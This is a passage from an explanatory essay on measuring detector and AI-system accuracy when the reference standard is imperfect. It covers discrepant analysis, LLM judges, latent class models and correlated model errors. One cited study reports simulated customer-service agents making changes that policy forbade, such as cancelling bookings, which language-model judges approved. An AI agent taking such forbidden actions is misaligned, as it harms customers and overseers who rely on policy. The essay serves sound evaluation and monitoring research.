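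| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 | |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (*J* = 0.09) than Qwen's (*J* = 0.38). Using the same error rates for both models nearly tripled a result that was already in the wrong direction. Using separate rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful.

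Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each system and reporting them with their intervals. Finding no clear difference between the rates isn't enough to justify using the same rates for every system. On mathematics questions, where the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, although the two models were practically level.

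### Why the correction fails for unflagged accounts

The bank's random sample of 2,000 unflagged accounts contained 9 true cases. Investigators with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would confirm about 7 of them and wrongly confirm about 100 of the 1,991 innocent accounts. Without a correction, 107 confirmed cases in 2,000 would suggest nearly 5,200 missed cases among all unflagged accounts, instead of the actual 439.

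On average, the correction gives the right answer:

(0.0534 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.45% of 96,769 accounts, or about 439

But it does so by subtracting 5% from 5.34%, so a small error in either figure can exceed the difference. The standard error is about 650 cases, compared with 145 when the investigators were infallible, and the 95% interval runs from zero to about 1,700 missed cases. Even this interval assumes that the bank knows its investigators' error rates exactly. If their specificity on these accounts were 94.5% instead of 95%, the estimate would average about 1,080 missed cases, and at 95.5% it would average less than zero. If the bank had estimated the specificity from 200 innocent accounts, the standard error would be about 2,100 cases, more than twice the number of launderers at the bank.

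The specificity would also have to come from similar accounts. Investigators probably clear a quiet savings account more reliably than an innocent account with strange transactions, so a figure measured on alerts would not apply here.

A second opinion helps much more than a bigger sample. Suppose another investigator reviews the 107 confirmed accounts, and only those that both investigators confirm count. This takes about 5% more work and leaves about 6 true cases and 5 innocent accounts. Correcting for the new error rates then gives a standard error of about 250, down from 650. This works only if the two investigators make their mistakes independently. If the first wrongly confirms an innocent market trader because of cash deposits, the second may well do the same.

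### Combining several imperfect checks

In a 2019 review, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues group the available methods by what the evaluator has to work with. One group addresses verification bias. Another contains corrections like those above, for an imperfect reference standard whose error rates are known. For cases where those rates are unknown, the review lists four ways to combine several imperfect standards: composite reference standards, expert panels, re-testing of disagreements, and latent class models, which estimate the error rates from the pattern of agreement. The last group includes measuring how often two tests agree, which the reviewers consider too weak to use on its own.

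A composite reference standard combines several checks according to a rule fixed in advance. The choice of rule matters a great deal. The table applies four rules to the bank's alerts, assuming that every investigator has the same error rates and that their mistakes are independent:

| An alert counts as a find if | Sensitivity | Specificity | Old rules' finds | AI system's finds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
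| One investigator confirms it | 80% | 95% | 287.5 | 437.5 | 1.52 |
| Either of two confirms it | 96% | 90.3% | 423 | 553 | 1.31 |
| Both of two confirm it | 64% | 99.8% | 152 | 322 | 2.11 |
| At least two of three confirm it | 89.6% | 99.3% | 221 | 453 | 2.05 |
| Truth | | | 230 | 500 | 2.17 |

If either investigator's verdict is enough to count an alert as laundering, the count includes nearly all the launderers, but the comparison gets worse because most alerts are innocent and each now has two chances of being wrongly flagged. Requiring both to agree gives nearly the right ratio but misses over a third of the true cases. The majority rule gives the counts closest to the true ones.

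*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which adding a test to the reference makes a new test look worse than it is. The new test has a true sensitivity of 80%, and it also scores 80% against a reference that misses half of all cases but never gives a false alarm. Adding a second, less specific test to the reference catches more cases but lowers the new test's apparent sensitivity to 52.5%, because the composite reference now counts as cases some healthy people whom the new test correctly clears. Shared mistakes can raise the apparent sensitivity. If the new test and the original reference tend to detect the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, it rises to 96%.

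Expert panels replace the fixed rule with discussion. They are common in medicine because most conditions have no single error-free test (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013, *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*). A panel can weigh evidence that a rule would ignore, but its members can also influence one another, in which case three opinions may provide little more information than one.

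Organisers must also decide whether the panel should see the result of the test under evaluation. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the protocol for a trial comparing two kinds of bowel scan, describes the trade-off. A panel that sees the scans may rely on them and make them look more accurate than they are, but a panel that doesn't may get the diagnosis wrong. One compromise is for the panel to record a verdict without the scans, then look at them and decide again. The protocol rejects this as too slow for a large trial, but it could suit an evaluation of a few hundred alerts, where the difference between the two verdicts would show how much the AI system's reasons sway the panel.

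Panels usually have to answer yes or no, even when they are unsure. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, warn that this can bias estimates of a test's accuracy. Recording how confident the panel is in each verdict would at least let evaluators check whether the result depends on the doubtful cases.

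### Re-testing only the disagreements

In discrepant analysis, the evaluator compares a new detector with an imperfect reference standard, applies a better check only where they disagree, and recalculates the scores. A review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues notes that experts generally advise against this method because its estimates are biased.

The bias is easiest to see with a detector that has no skill. Suppose a collection of 2,000 items includes 200 true cases, and the detector flags items by tossing a coin. The reference standard has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so it labels 250 items as cases, of which 160 are true cases. The coin flags 125 of the 250, so its apparent sensitivity is 50%.

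Now a perfect judge re-examines the disagreements. The judge finds 20 true cases among the 875 items that only the coin flagged, and these now count as hits. Of the 125 items that only the reference labelled as cases, 45 turn out not to be cases, so they no longer count as misses. The coin now has 145 apparent hits and 80 misses, which raises its sensitivity to 64%.

The judge made no mistakes, but 45 of the 125 items on which the coin and the reference agreed were also innocent, and nobody re-examined them. Re-testing disagreements can turn apparent errors into successes, but finding errors among the apparent successes requires re-testing agreements.

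Published evaluations show the same one-way change in scores. In *Evaluation of the QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, a new test for brain infections disagreed with the comparison results 21 times. Further investigation supported the new test in nine of those cases, five of them apparent false positives and four apparent false negatives. Some of the comparison results were wrong, but investigating the disagreements could only improve the new test's score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* handles this better by reporting the results of its investigation into the disagreements without changing the headline figures.

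When evaluators find real flaws among an AI system's "false positives", they are tempted to recheck only the cases where the system and the reference standard disagree. The remedy is to also recheck a random sample of the cases where they agree, and weight the results to account for the sampling.

### When the detector helps to define the truth

Incorporation bias arises when a detector's own output forms part of the reference standard. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, for example, settled disagreements about respiratory viruses by a majority vote of three tests, including the one under evaluation. That test was therefore counted as correct whenever at least one of the other two agreed with it.

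A reference standard can even be the output of one of the systems being scored, as in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026). Its reference set consists of 44 findings from Snyk Code, a program sold by the security company Snyk that searches source code for vulnerabilities. The findings came from ten small JavaScript projects, and the benchmark ran five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models on the same projects. It scored each system by F1, which combines precision and recall. Snyk Code scored 100% because it was compared with its own findings, and the best Claude configuration scored 75.4%.

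Tal and colleagues, who work for Snyk, acknowledge that treating the reference set as the truth would be circular, and that Snyk Code's 100% score means only that it repeated its own findings. But they highlight a "24.6-point gap" between Claude and Snyk Code, which readers could easily mistake for a difference in accuracy. F1 depends on how many findings two lists share and how long each list is, so it stays the same if the lists swap roles. If Claude's findings had been the reference set, Claude would have scored 100% and Snyk Code roughly 75%.

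Such a score does not separate false alarms from real flaws that the reference tool missed. In one project, all 25 Claude runs reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. Tal and colleagues think it is probably real, but it counted against Claude because Snyk Code had not reported it. In another project, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that was also missing from the reference set, but Claude was wrong because the function it flagged only printed the query and never sent it to a database. Both reports were scored as errors and both appeared in every run, so only someone who reads the code can tell them apart.

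HSBC's suspicious activity reports have a milder form of this bias, because the investigators who decide whether to file them can see the model's reasons.

### Language models as judges

Evaluators now often use a language model as the judge, since it can read thousands of items for less than an expert would charge for a few dozen. Like any other judge, the model has a sensitivity and a specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes having people label a small sample, estimating the model's error rates from it, and applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to the rest.

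But the human labels alone would give an unbiased estimate, so the language model is useful only if it makes that estimate more precise. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally accurate on good and bad items must be right at least 85% of the time for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one from the human labels alone, even in the most favourable case, where half the items are good. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none met the condition, although a small model did on an easier benchmark. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences in 68% of about 55,000 such comparisons. People often disagree about which answer is better, so even an excellent judge would fall well short of 100% on this task.

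Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. The evaluator takes the judge's average verdict on the unlabelled items and adds the average difference between the human and machine verdicts in the labelled sample:

estimate = judge's share (unlabelled items) + [human share − judge's share] (labelled sample)

Suppose a language model with the investigators' error rates reads all 1,250 of the AI system's alerts, and infallible experts label a random 200. On average, the experts confirm 80 of the 200 (40%) and the model confirms 70 (35%). The model also confirms 35% of the other 1,050 alerts, so the estimated share of correct alerts is 35% + (40% − 35%) = 40%.

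| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' 200 labels alone | 40% | 33% to 47% |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 40% | 33% to 47% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 40% | 35% to 45% |

Here the Rogan-Gladen correction is no more precise than the experts' labels alone, while prediction-powered inference is as precise as about 320 expert labels would be. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance of the two in large samples. It also analyses PPI++, a refinement that gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative about the truth. If the judge is useless, the estimate uses only the human labels and avoids dividing by a *J* close to zero.

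The two methods fail in different circumstances. If the bank applied the same 5-point adjustment to the old rules' alerts, of which the model confirms 12.5%, it would estimate their precision at 17.5%, when the true precision is 10%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would give 10%, because the model's sensitivity and specificity can stay the same when true cases become rarer. But as Fiedler's biology questions show, those rates can also differ between systems, and then the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a wrong estimate. It is safest to label a random sample of each system's own alerts. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of prediction-powered inference also require evaluators to choose which items to label without regard to earlier results.

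A judge's precision transfers even less reliably from one dataset to another. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, used a detector to count false statements in language models' answers in 30 languages, then adjusted the counts for the detector's precision and recall. They measured both on answers into which GPT-4 had inserted false statements. If false statements are less common in ordinary answers, the detector's precision will be lower there and the adjusted rates will be too high.

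### Four evaluators and the same 2,160 episodes

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, shows how much can depend on the choice of judge. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, played customer service agents for an airline and a shop in 2,160 simulated episodes. Im scored every episode in four ways:

- The benchmark's own scoring compared the final state of the database with the correct one.
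- A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, read the transcript and passed or failed the agent.
- The same model judged again with the company's policy document to hand.
- A simple rule checked whether the agent had changed the database when it should have, and left it alone when it shouldn't.

When the language model judged an episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed about 96% of all episodes, while the benchmark passed 53%. Of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, the model passed 929. If the benchmark's scoring is right, the model's specificity is 8% and its *J* is about 0.06. The Rogan-Gladen correction would then turn a one-percentage-point error in the pass rate into a 16-point error.

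To find out which evaluator was closer to the truth, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 episodes without seeing any of the scores. They weighted their labels to represent all the episodes and estimated that about 57% of tasks were handled correctly. The benchmark's figure was close to this partly because its errors happened to offset each other, as it wrongly passed 7% of episodes and wrongly failed 11%.

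In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent made a change the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking the customer had no right to cancel. The language model approved all 11, with or without the policy document. The simple rule caught them all, but it requires knowing in advance whether each task calls for a change.

A stronger judge helped only partly. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model, passed 6 of the 11 without the policy. With the policy it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes in which the agent had done everything right. The judge's error rates therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, so evaluators need to measure them again whenever either changes.

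The human labels are also open to doubt. The two annotators work for the same organisation, and they initially agreed in only 65% of episodes on whether the agent had followed the policy. After they met to clarify the criteria, agreement rose to 74%, but Cohen's kappa was still only 0.31. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. When scored against the resulting labels, none of the four evaluators judged policy compliance better than a rule that always answers "compliant".

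## Latent class models

Correcting for a fallible reference standard requires its error rates, which evaluators usually measure on items whose true status they know. Latent class models estimate error rates without such items. They treat every source of verdicts, including human experts, as a fallible detector, and use the pattern of agreement among the sources to estimate how often each one errs.

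The model assumes that every item belongs to one of two latent (hidden) classes, either true cases or everything else. It also assumes conditional independence, meaning that among items of the same class, knowing one detector's result doesn't help predict another's. If this holds, two detectors can agree more often than chance only because both respond to an item's class, so such agreement is a sign of accuracy.

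### Counting the unknowns

*R* detectors sort items into 2ᴿ patterns of verdicts. The shares of items in these patterns add up to 100%, so 2ᴿ − 1 of them can vary freely. The unknowns are each detector's sensitivity and specificity, plus the prevalence.

| Detectors | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 |

Two detectors are therefore too few in a single population. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by using two populations with different prevalences. If each test has the same error rates in both, there are six free frequencies for six unknowns. Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, called Mantoux and Tine:

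| Positive result on | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests | 14 | 887 |
| Mantoux only | 4 | 31 |
| Tine only | 9 | 37 |
| Neither | 528 | 367 |

From these counts, Hui and Walter estimated that 2.7% of the people tested in the school district and 71.7% of those in the sanatorium had tuberculosis. They also estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. These figures are close to the 3.0% and 3.3% that the tests missed among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture.

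The equations have a second, mirror-image solution that fits the data equally well. In it, 97.3% of the school district has tuberculosis and both tests are nearly always wrong. Hui and Walter exclude this solution by assuming that a useful test has a positive Youden's *J* (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The other assumptions are harder to defend. A bank could use its retail and business customers as the two populations, but if launderers are harder to spot among businesses, a detector's sensitivity will differ between the two groups. Hui and Walter suggest that independence is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The two skin tests in their own example could easily miss the same patients, although the culture results suggest this did little harm.

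### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

With three or more detectors, one population is enough. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of people who record information about patients when nobody knows the correct entries. For yes-or-no verdicts, the method works like this:

1. Guess each item's class, for example by majority vote.
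2. Use the guesses to estimate the prevalence and each detector's error rates.
3. Use those estimates to calculate the probability that each item is a true case.
4. Estimate the prevalence and error rates again, counting each item as a true case in proportion to its probability.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates stop changing.

The calculation in step 3 is:

probability = π*A* / (π*A* + (1 − π)*B*)

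Here π is the prevalence. *A* is the probability of the item's verdicts if the item is a true case, found by multiplying the probabilities of each detector's verdict. *B* is the same product if the item is not a true case. Multiplying is valid only if the detectors are conditionally independent.

Evaluators of AI systems now use versions of this method. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) estimate the error rates of human annotators and give an AI system partial credit when its answer is probably but not certainly correct. They report that this produces more stable rankings of AI systems than majority voting. Stable rankings can still be wrong, and their theoretical argument for stability assumes that the statistical model is correct.

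### Solving for three detectors

With three detectors, the seven unknowns can be calculated directly. *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) derives formulas of this kind to show how the estimates depend on agreement between pairs of tests and among all three.

Let *m*₁ be the share of items that detector 1 flags, *m*₁₂ the share that detectors 1 and 2 both flag, and *m*₁₂₃ the share that all three flag. The covariance of two detectors is the share that both flag minus the share expected by chance. Under conditional independence, it equals:

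*c*₁₂ = *m*₁₂ − *m*₁*m*₂ = π(1 − π)*J*₁*J*₂

The three pairs give three such equations. A fourth comes from the third central moment, which extends the covariance to three detectors:

*t* = *m*₁₂₃ − *m*₁*m*₂₃ − *m*₂*m*₁₃ − *m*₃*m*₁₂ + 2*m*₁*m*₂*m*₃ = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)*J*₁*J*₂*J*₃

Dividing *t*² by the product of the three covariances cancels every *J* and leaves only the prevalence:

*g* = *t*² / (*c*₁₂*c*₁₃*c*₂₃) = (1 − 2π)² / (π(1 − π))

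If true cases are in the minority, the solution is:

π = ½[1 − √(*g* / (*g* + 4))]

The error rates follow from the prevalence. For detector 1:

*J*₁ = √(*c*₁₂*c*₁₃ / (*c*₂₃π(1 − π)))

sensitivity = *m*₁ + (1 − π)*J*₁

specificity = 1 − *m*₁ + π*J*₁

### A third detector at the invented bank

Suppose the bank adds a review team that searches the accounts without seeing either system's results. The team flags 60% of the easy true cases and 20% of the hard ones, or 360 in total, along with 1,000 innocent accounts. Within each group (easy cases, hard cases and innocent accounts), its verdicts are independent of the two systems' verdicts. The old rules and the AI system still share 150 false alarms.

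Nobody checks the flagged accounts, so the model uses only the number of accounts with each pattern of flags. The covariances are 0.00290 for the rules and the AI system, 0.00116 for the rules and the team, and 0.00219 for the AI system and the team. The third moment is 0.000885, so *g* is about 107 and the prevalence is 0.91%, or 911 cases. The AI system's *J* is 0.78, and its estimated sensitivity is 0.0125 + 0.991 × 0.78, or 79%.

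The next table compares these estimates with the true values and with the estimates the model would produce if all false alarms overlapped only by chance. In that case, the rules and the AI system would share about 16 false alarms instead of 150.

| | Truth | Model, chance overlap only | Model, 150 shared false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 491 | 911 |
| AI system's sensitivity | 50% | 79% | 79% |
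| Old rules' sensitivity | 23% | 43% | 43% |
| Review team's sensitivity | 36% | 59% | 32% |

The total of 911 looks like a success, but it is close to 1,000 only because two large errors nearly cancel out. The model's estimates for each pattern show them (the figures are rounded averages, so they may not add up exactly):

| Flagged by | Accounts | True cases | Cases the model infers |
|---|---|---|---|
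| All three | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| Rules and AI | 220 | 71 | 210 |
| Rules and team | 48 | 28 | 27 |
| AI and team | 136 | 130 | 131 |
| Rules only | 1,933 | 33 | 57 |
| AI only | 795 | 201 | 276 |
| Team only | 1,077 | 104 | 36 |
| None | 95,692 | 335 | 76 |

The model counts nearly all of the 220 accounts flagged by only the rules and the AI system as launderers, although two-thirds belong to innocent customers such as the market trader. It also estimates far too few cases among the unflagged accounts. If the false alarms overlapped only by chance, the model would still make this second error but not the first, so the total would fall to 491.

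The AI system's estimated sensitivity is the same in both versions because, when true cases are rare, it depends mainly on the accounts that both other detectors flag. The estimate is roughly the share of those accounts that the AI system also flags, after an allowance for chance overlap. The rules and the team both flag 126 true cases, and the AI system catches 98 of them, or 78%. Since 120 of the 126 are easy, the estimate is in effect the system's sensitivity to easy cases.

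Shared false alarms also lower the review team's estimated sensitivity, from 59% to 32%. The team rarely flags the innocent customers that both systems flag, so the model counts them as cases the team missed.

The hidden class that the model finds is whatever the detectors tend to agree on. It consists mostly of laundering cases that are easy to detect if the detectors' false alarms overlap only by chance, but it also includes many innocent accounts with unusual activity if the detectors share false alarms. The mathematics does not require the class to match the bank's definition of laundering.

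Checking the model's fit would not help, because with seven unknowns and seven free frequencies it reproduces every count exactly in both versions.

### Testing the assumption with more detectors

With more detectors, there are more observed frequencies than the model needs to estimate its parameters, so a model that assumes independence can fail to fit. In *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018) applied five tests for infection with *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, to samples from 623 patients. All five tests were negative for 522 patients and positive for 41, so the results differed for only 60.

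The researchers compared three models. The first assumed the five tests were independent, the second allowed all of them to be related, and the third allowed only the three that detect the bacterium's antigens to be related.

| | All five tests positive | All five tests negative |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 41 | 522 |
| Independence | 34.2 | 519.6 |
| All tests related | 42.4 | 521.2 |
| Three antigen tests related | 40.2 | 522.1 |

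Statistical tests rejected the first two models. They narrowly failed to reject the third, although checks on pairs of diagnostic tests still found some unexplained dependence. The third model estimated prevalence at 10.5%, with an interval of 8.4% to 13.3%, compared with 9.0% from bacterial culture alone. It also estimated that culture detects 82% of infections.

This use of latent class models is more careful than most, because the researchers had a biological reason to expect the three antigen tests to make similar mistakes. Fit alone is a poor guide to the right form of dependence. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed, according to a summary by the National Institutes of Health, that the estimates are sensitive to the form of dependence assumed, yet it is generally almost impossible to tell the competing models apart.

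Pepe and Janes were more critical in 2005, arguing that the estimates have no basis when conditional independence fails and cautioning against using the approach in practice. The journal version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), concludes more mildly that researchers must justify their assumptions with a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests work. The *Campylobacter* study comes close to meeting this standard. It would be harder to meet for AI systems, since developers often can't explain why a system flags a particular item.

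A recent pathology study shows how much can depend on this choice. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) estimates how often an AI system would agree with a new pathologist. It uses the verdicts that five pathologists gave on 1,144 locations in breast cancer images, with and without suggestions from a separate algorithm. Its models place each location on a hidden scale of detectability instead of in one of two hidden classes, but they need similar assumptions about shared errors.

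One model estimated agreement at 53% and another at 58%. When Olayinka varied the dependence between AI and human verdicts, the estimates ranged from about 41% to 64%. The difference between working with and without suggestions stayed close to zero throughout, so that comparison seemed more reliable than the estimated level of agreement.

Olayinka then tested the two main models on simulated data with known answers. In one scenario, the dependence between AI and human verdicts differed between the two working conditions. The 95% intervals for the difference should have contained the true value in about 95 of the 100 simulated datasets, but both models' intervals missed it in all 100. A comparison between systems can fail in the same way if one shares more errors with the reviewers than the other does.

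### Language models that make the same mistakes

Several language models could serve as the three or more detectors the method needs, but they often share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected if they chose among wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

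Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore violate the independence assumption more than weaker ones, although they make fewer errors.

Other tasks show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

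Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For *k* judges with an average correlation of *φ*, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is:

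*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The panel's majority vote was right on 72% of questions. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Dawid and Skene's method and other ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, because Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed. But evaluators most need a second opinion on items like these.

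Choosing models from different families doesn't solve the problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The verdicts came from simple classifiers, called probes, applied to the models' internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, such pairing raised that share slightly.

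When errors are rare, even a weak correlation can have a large effect. Among the bank's innocent accounts, a correlation of only 0.11 between the rules' and the AI system's verdicts produces nearly ten times as many shared false alarms as chance would, and raises the model's total from 491 to 911.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly is an even weaker substitute for independent detectors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) develops a latent class model that allows for correlation among repeated answers. In its tests, one small model accepted 79% of incorrect responses. If the model's answers varied randomly from one attempt to the next, a majority vote over many attempts would accept nearly all of the incorrect responses.

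### Adding outside information

One remedy is to add terms for dependence to the model. The probability that two detectors both flag a true case then becomes the product of their sensitivities plus a covariance. At the bank, the rules and the AI system both flag the same 16.9% of true cases. If they were independent, this overlap would be 0.23 × 0.50 = 11.5%, so the covariance is 0.054. The model needs a second term for their shared false alarms.

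Two tests in one population have five unknowns but only three free frequencies (Ling, Pai and colleagues, 2014, *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*), so outside information about at least two of the unknowns is necessary. Each dependence term adds another unknown, so a model with two of them needs outside information about at least four.

Ling and colleagues supply this information as prior distributions, which describe how plausible each value is before the analysis begins. For a tuberculosis skin test, they used earlier studies to set a sensitivity prior of 70% to 80%, which has about as much weight as results from 300 people known to be infected. They needed separate specificity priors for India (96% to 99%) and Portugal (55% to 65%), because later vaccinations in Portugal cause more false positives.

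The bank could take its priors from planted accounts. A well-designed set of 200 put the AI system's sensitivity between 43% and 57%. The latent class model's estimate of 79% is far above this range, so the bank would know that either the planted accounts or the model's assumptions were misleading.

Checking a random sample of real accounts is better still. According to the National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found in a follow-up study that verifying even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. At the bank, investigators could check 50 of the 220 accounts that only the rules and the AI system flagged. The model predicts that about 48 of the 50 are launderers, but the investigators would find about 16. They should also sample the unflagged accounts, where 2,000 checks would find about seven launderers instead of the one or two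 that the model predicts.

Evaluators who have no verified sample can still calculate a range without assuming independence. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that verdicts alone leave the prevalence completely undetermined if errors can depend on each other in any way. Minimum values for a detector's sensitivity and specificity, obtained from outside evidence, narrow the range. If a detector flags a share *w* of the items, has a sensitivity of at least *a* and has a specificity of at least *b*, then:

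(*w* + *b* − 1) / *b* ≤ π ≤ *w* / *a*

The AI system flags 1.25% of accounts. If the bank can show that the system's sensitivity is at least 43% and its specificity at least 99%, the number of launderers is between about 250 and 2,900. This range is wide, but it contains the true number even if the detectors share errors. If the bank could show only that specificity is at least 98.5%, the lower limit would fall to zero.

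### What disagreement proves

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) presents a method that avoids assumptions about how errors arise. The method lists every combination of answer key and error rates that could have produced the observed verdicts. If two detectors disagree about an item with a yes-or-no answer, one of them must be wrong. An evaluator can therefore set a minimum accuracy and raise an alarm if no answer key would allow every detector to meet it.

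In one example, human judges and GPT-4 compared 25 pairs of chatbot responses. The human judges preferred the first response 5 times, the second 10 times, and neither 10 times. GPT-4's totals were 4, 18 and 3. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that these totals are impossible if both judges are more than 46% correct on every type of answer. But both could be at least two-thirds correct on each type if the answer key had 6 first responses, 15 second responses and 4 ties. The totals therefore justify an alarm only if the required accuracy is above 67%.

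At the bank, the rules and the AI system disagree about 2,912 accounts, so they must make at least 2,912 errors between them. They make 4,090. The other 1,178 errors come from 589 accounts that both get wrong (439 missed launderers and 150 false alarms), each of which counts as two errors. The method can't detect these errors because it can't show that detectors are wrong when they agree. It also doesn't limit sensitivity here, because if the 319 accounts flagged by both systems were the only launderers, each system would have a sensitivity of 100%.

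Gorbett and colleagues found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether one number is larger than another and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The number of shared errors is therefore at least the number of such contradictions. A bank could similarly ask two language models whether an account's activity is suspicious and, in a separate prompt, whether it has an innocent explanation. The bank would need to define the two answers as exact opposites. This check would miss any account that both models consistently get wrong.

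## Estimating the total from the overlap of two systems

Latent class models need at least three detectors in a single population because they estimate false alarms as well as missed cases. If investigators have checked the flagged items and removed the false alarms, the three remaining unknowns are the two systems' sensitivities and the total number of true cases. Two systems supply three counts (cases found by both, by only the first, and by only the second), so an evaluator can solve for all three unknowns. Biologists have long used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

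### Counting frogs

Geer's (2015) column on measuring software security, *The Undiscovered*, explains the method with frogs in a pond. A biologist catches 41 frogs, marks them and puts them back. A week later the biologist catches 62 frogs, and 6 of them have marks. If the second catch is typical of the pond, 6/62 of all the frogs have marks. Since 41 frogs have marks, the pond contains about 41 × 62 / 6 ≈ 424 frogs.

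Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the sizes of the two catches, *m* the number of animals in both, and *N* the unknown total. The reasoning is then:

*m* / *n*₂ = *n*₁ / *N*, so *N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. When it is applied to detectors, *m* / *n*₁ is the share of the first system's finds that the second system also found, which estimates the second system's sensitivity.

The estimate is unstable when the overlap is small. With 5 marked frogs instead of 6 it would be 508, and with 7 it would be 363. It also tends to be too high, because a chance shortfall in the overlap raises it by more than an equal excess lowers it, and with no overlap at all it is infinite. Chapman's version removes most of this bias:

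*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

For the pond it gives 377 frogs, the figure Geer recommends. The usual formula for its variance is:

variance = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) / [(*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2)]

Here the standard error is 115 frogs, so the 95% interval runs from about 150 to 600.

### From wildlife to software

Eick and colleagues brought the method to software in 1992 (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*). Several people inspected the same document for defects, and each person's list counted as one catch. According to *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models*, an estimate of the remaining defects could help a team decide whether to inspect the document again.

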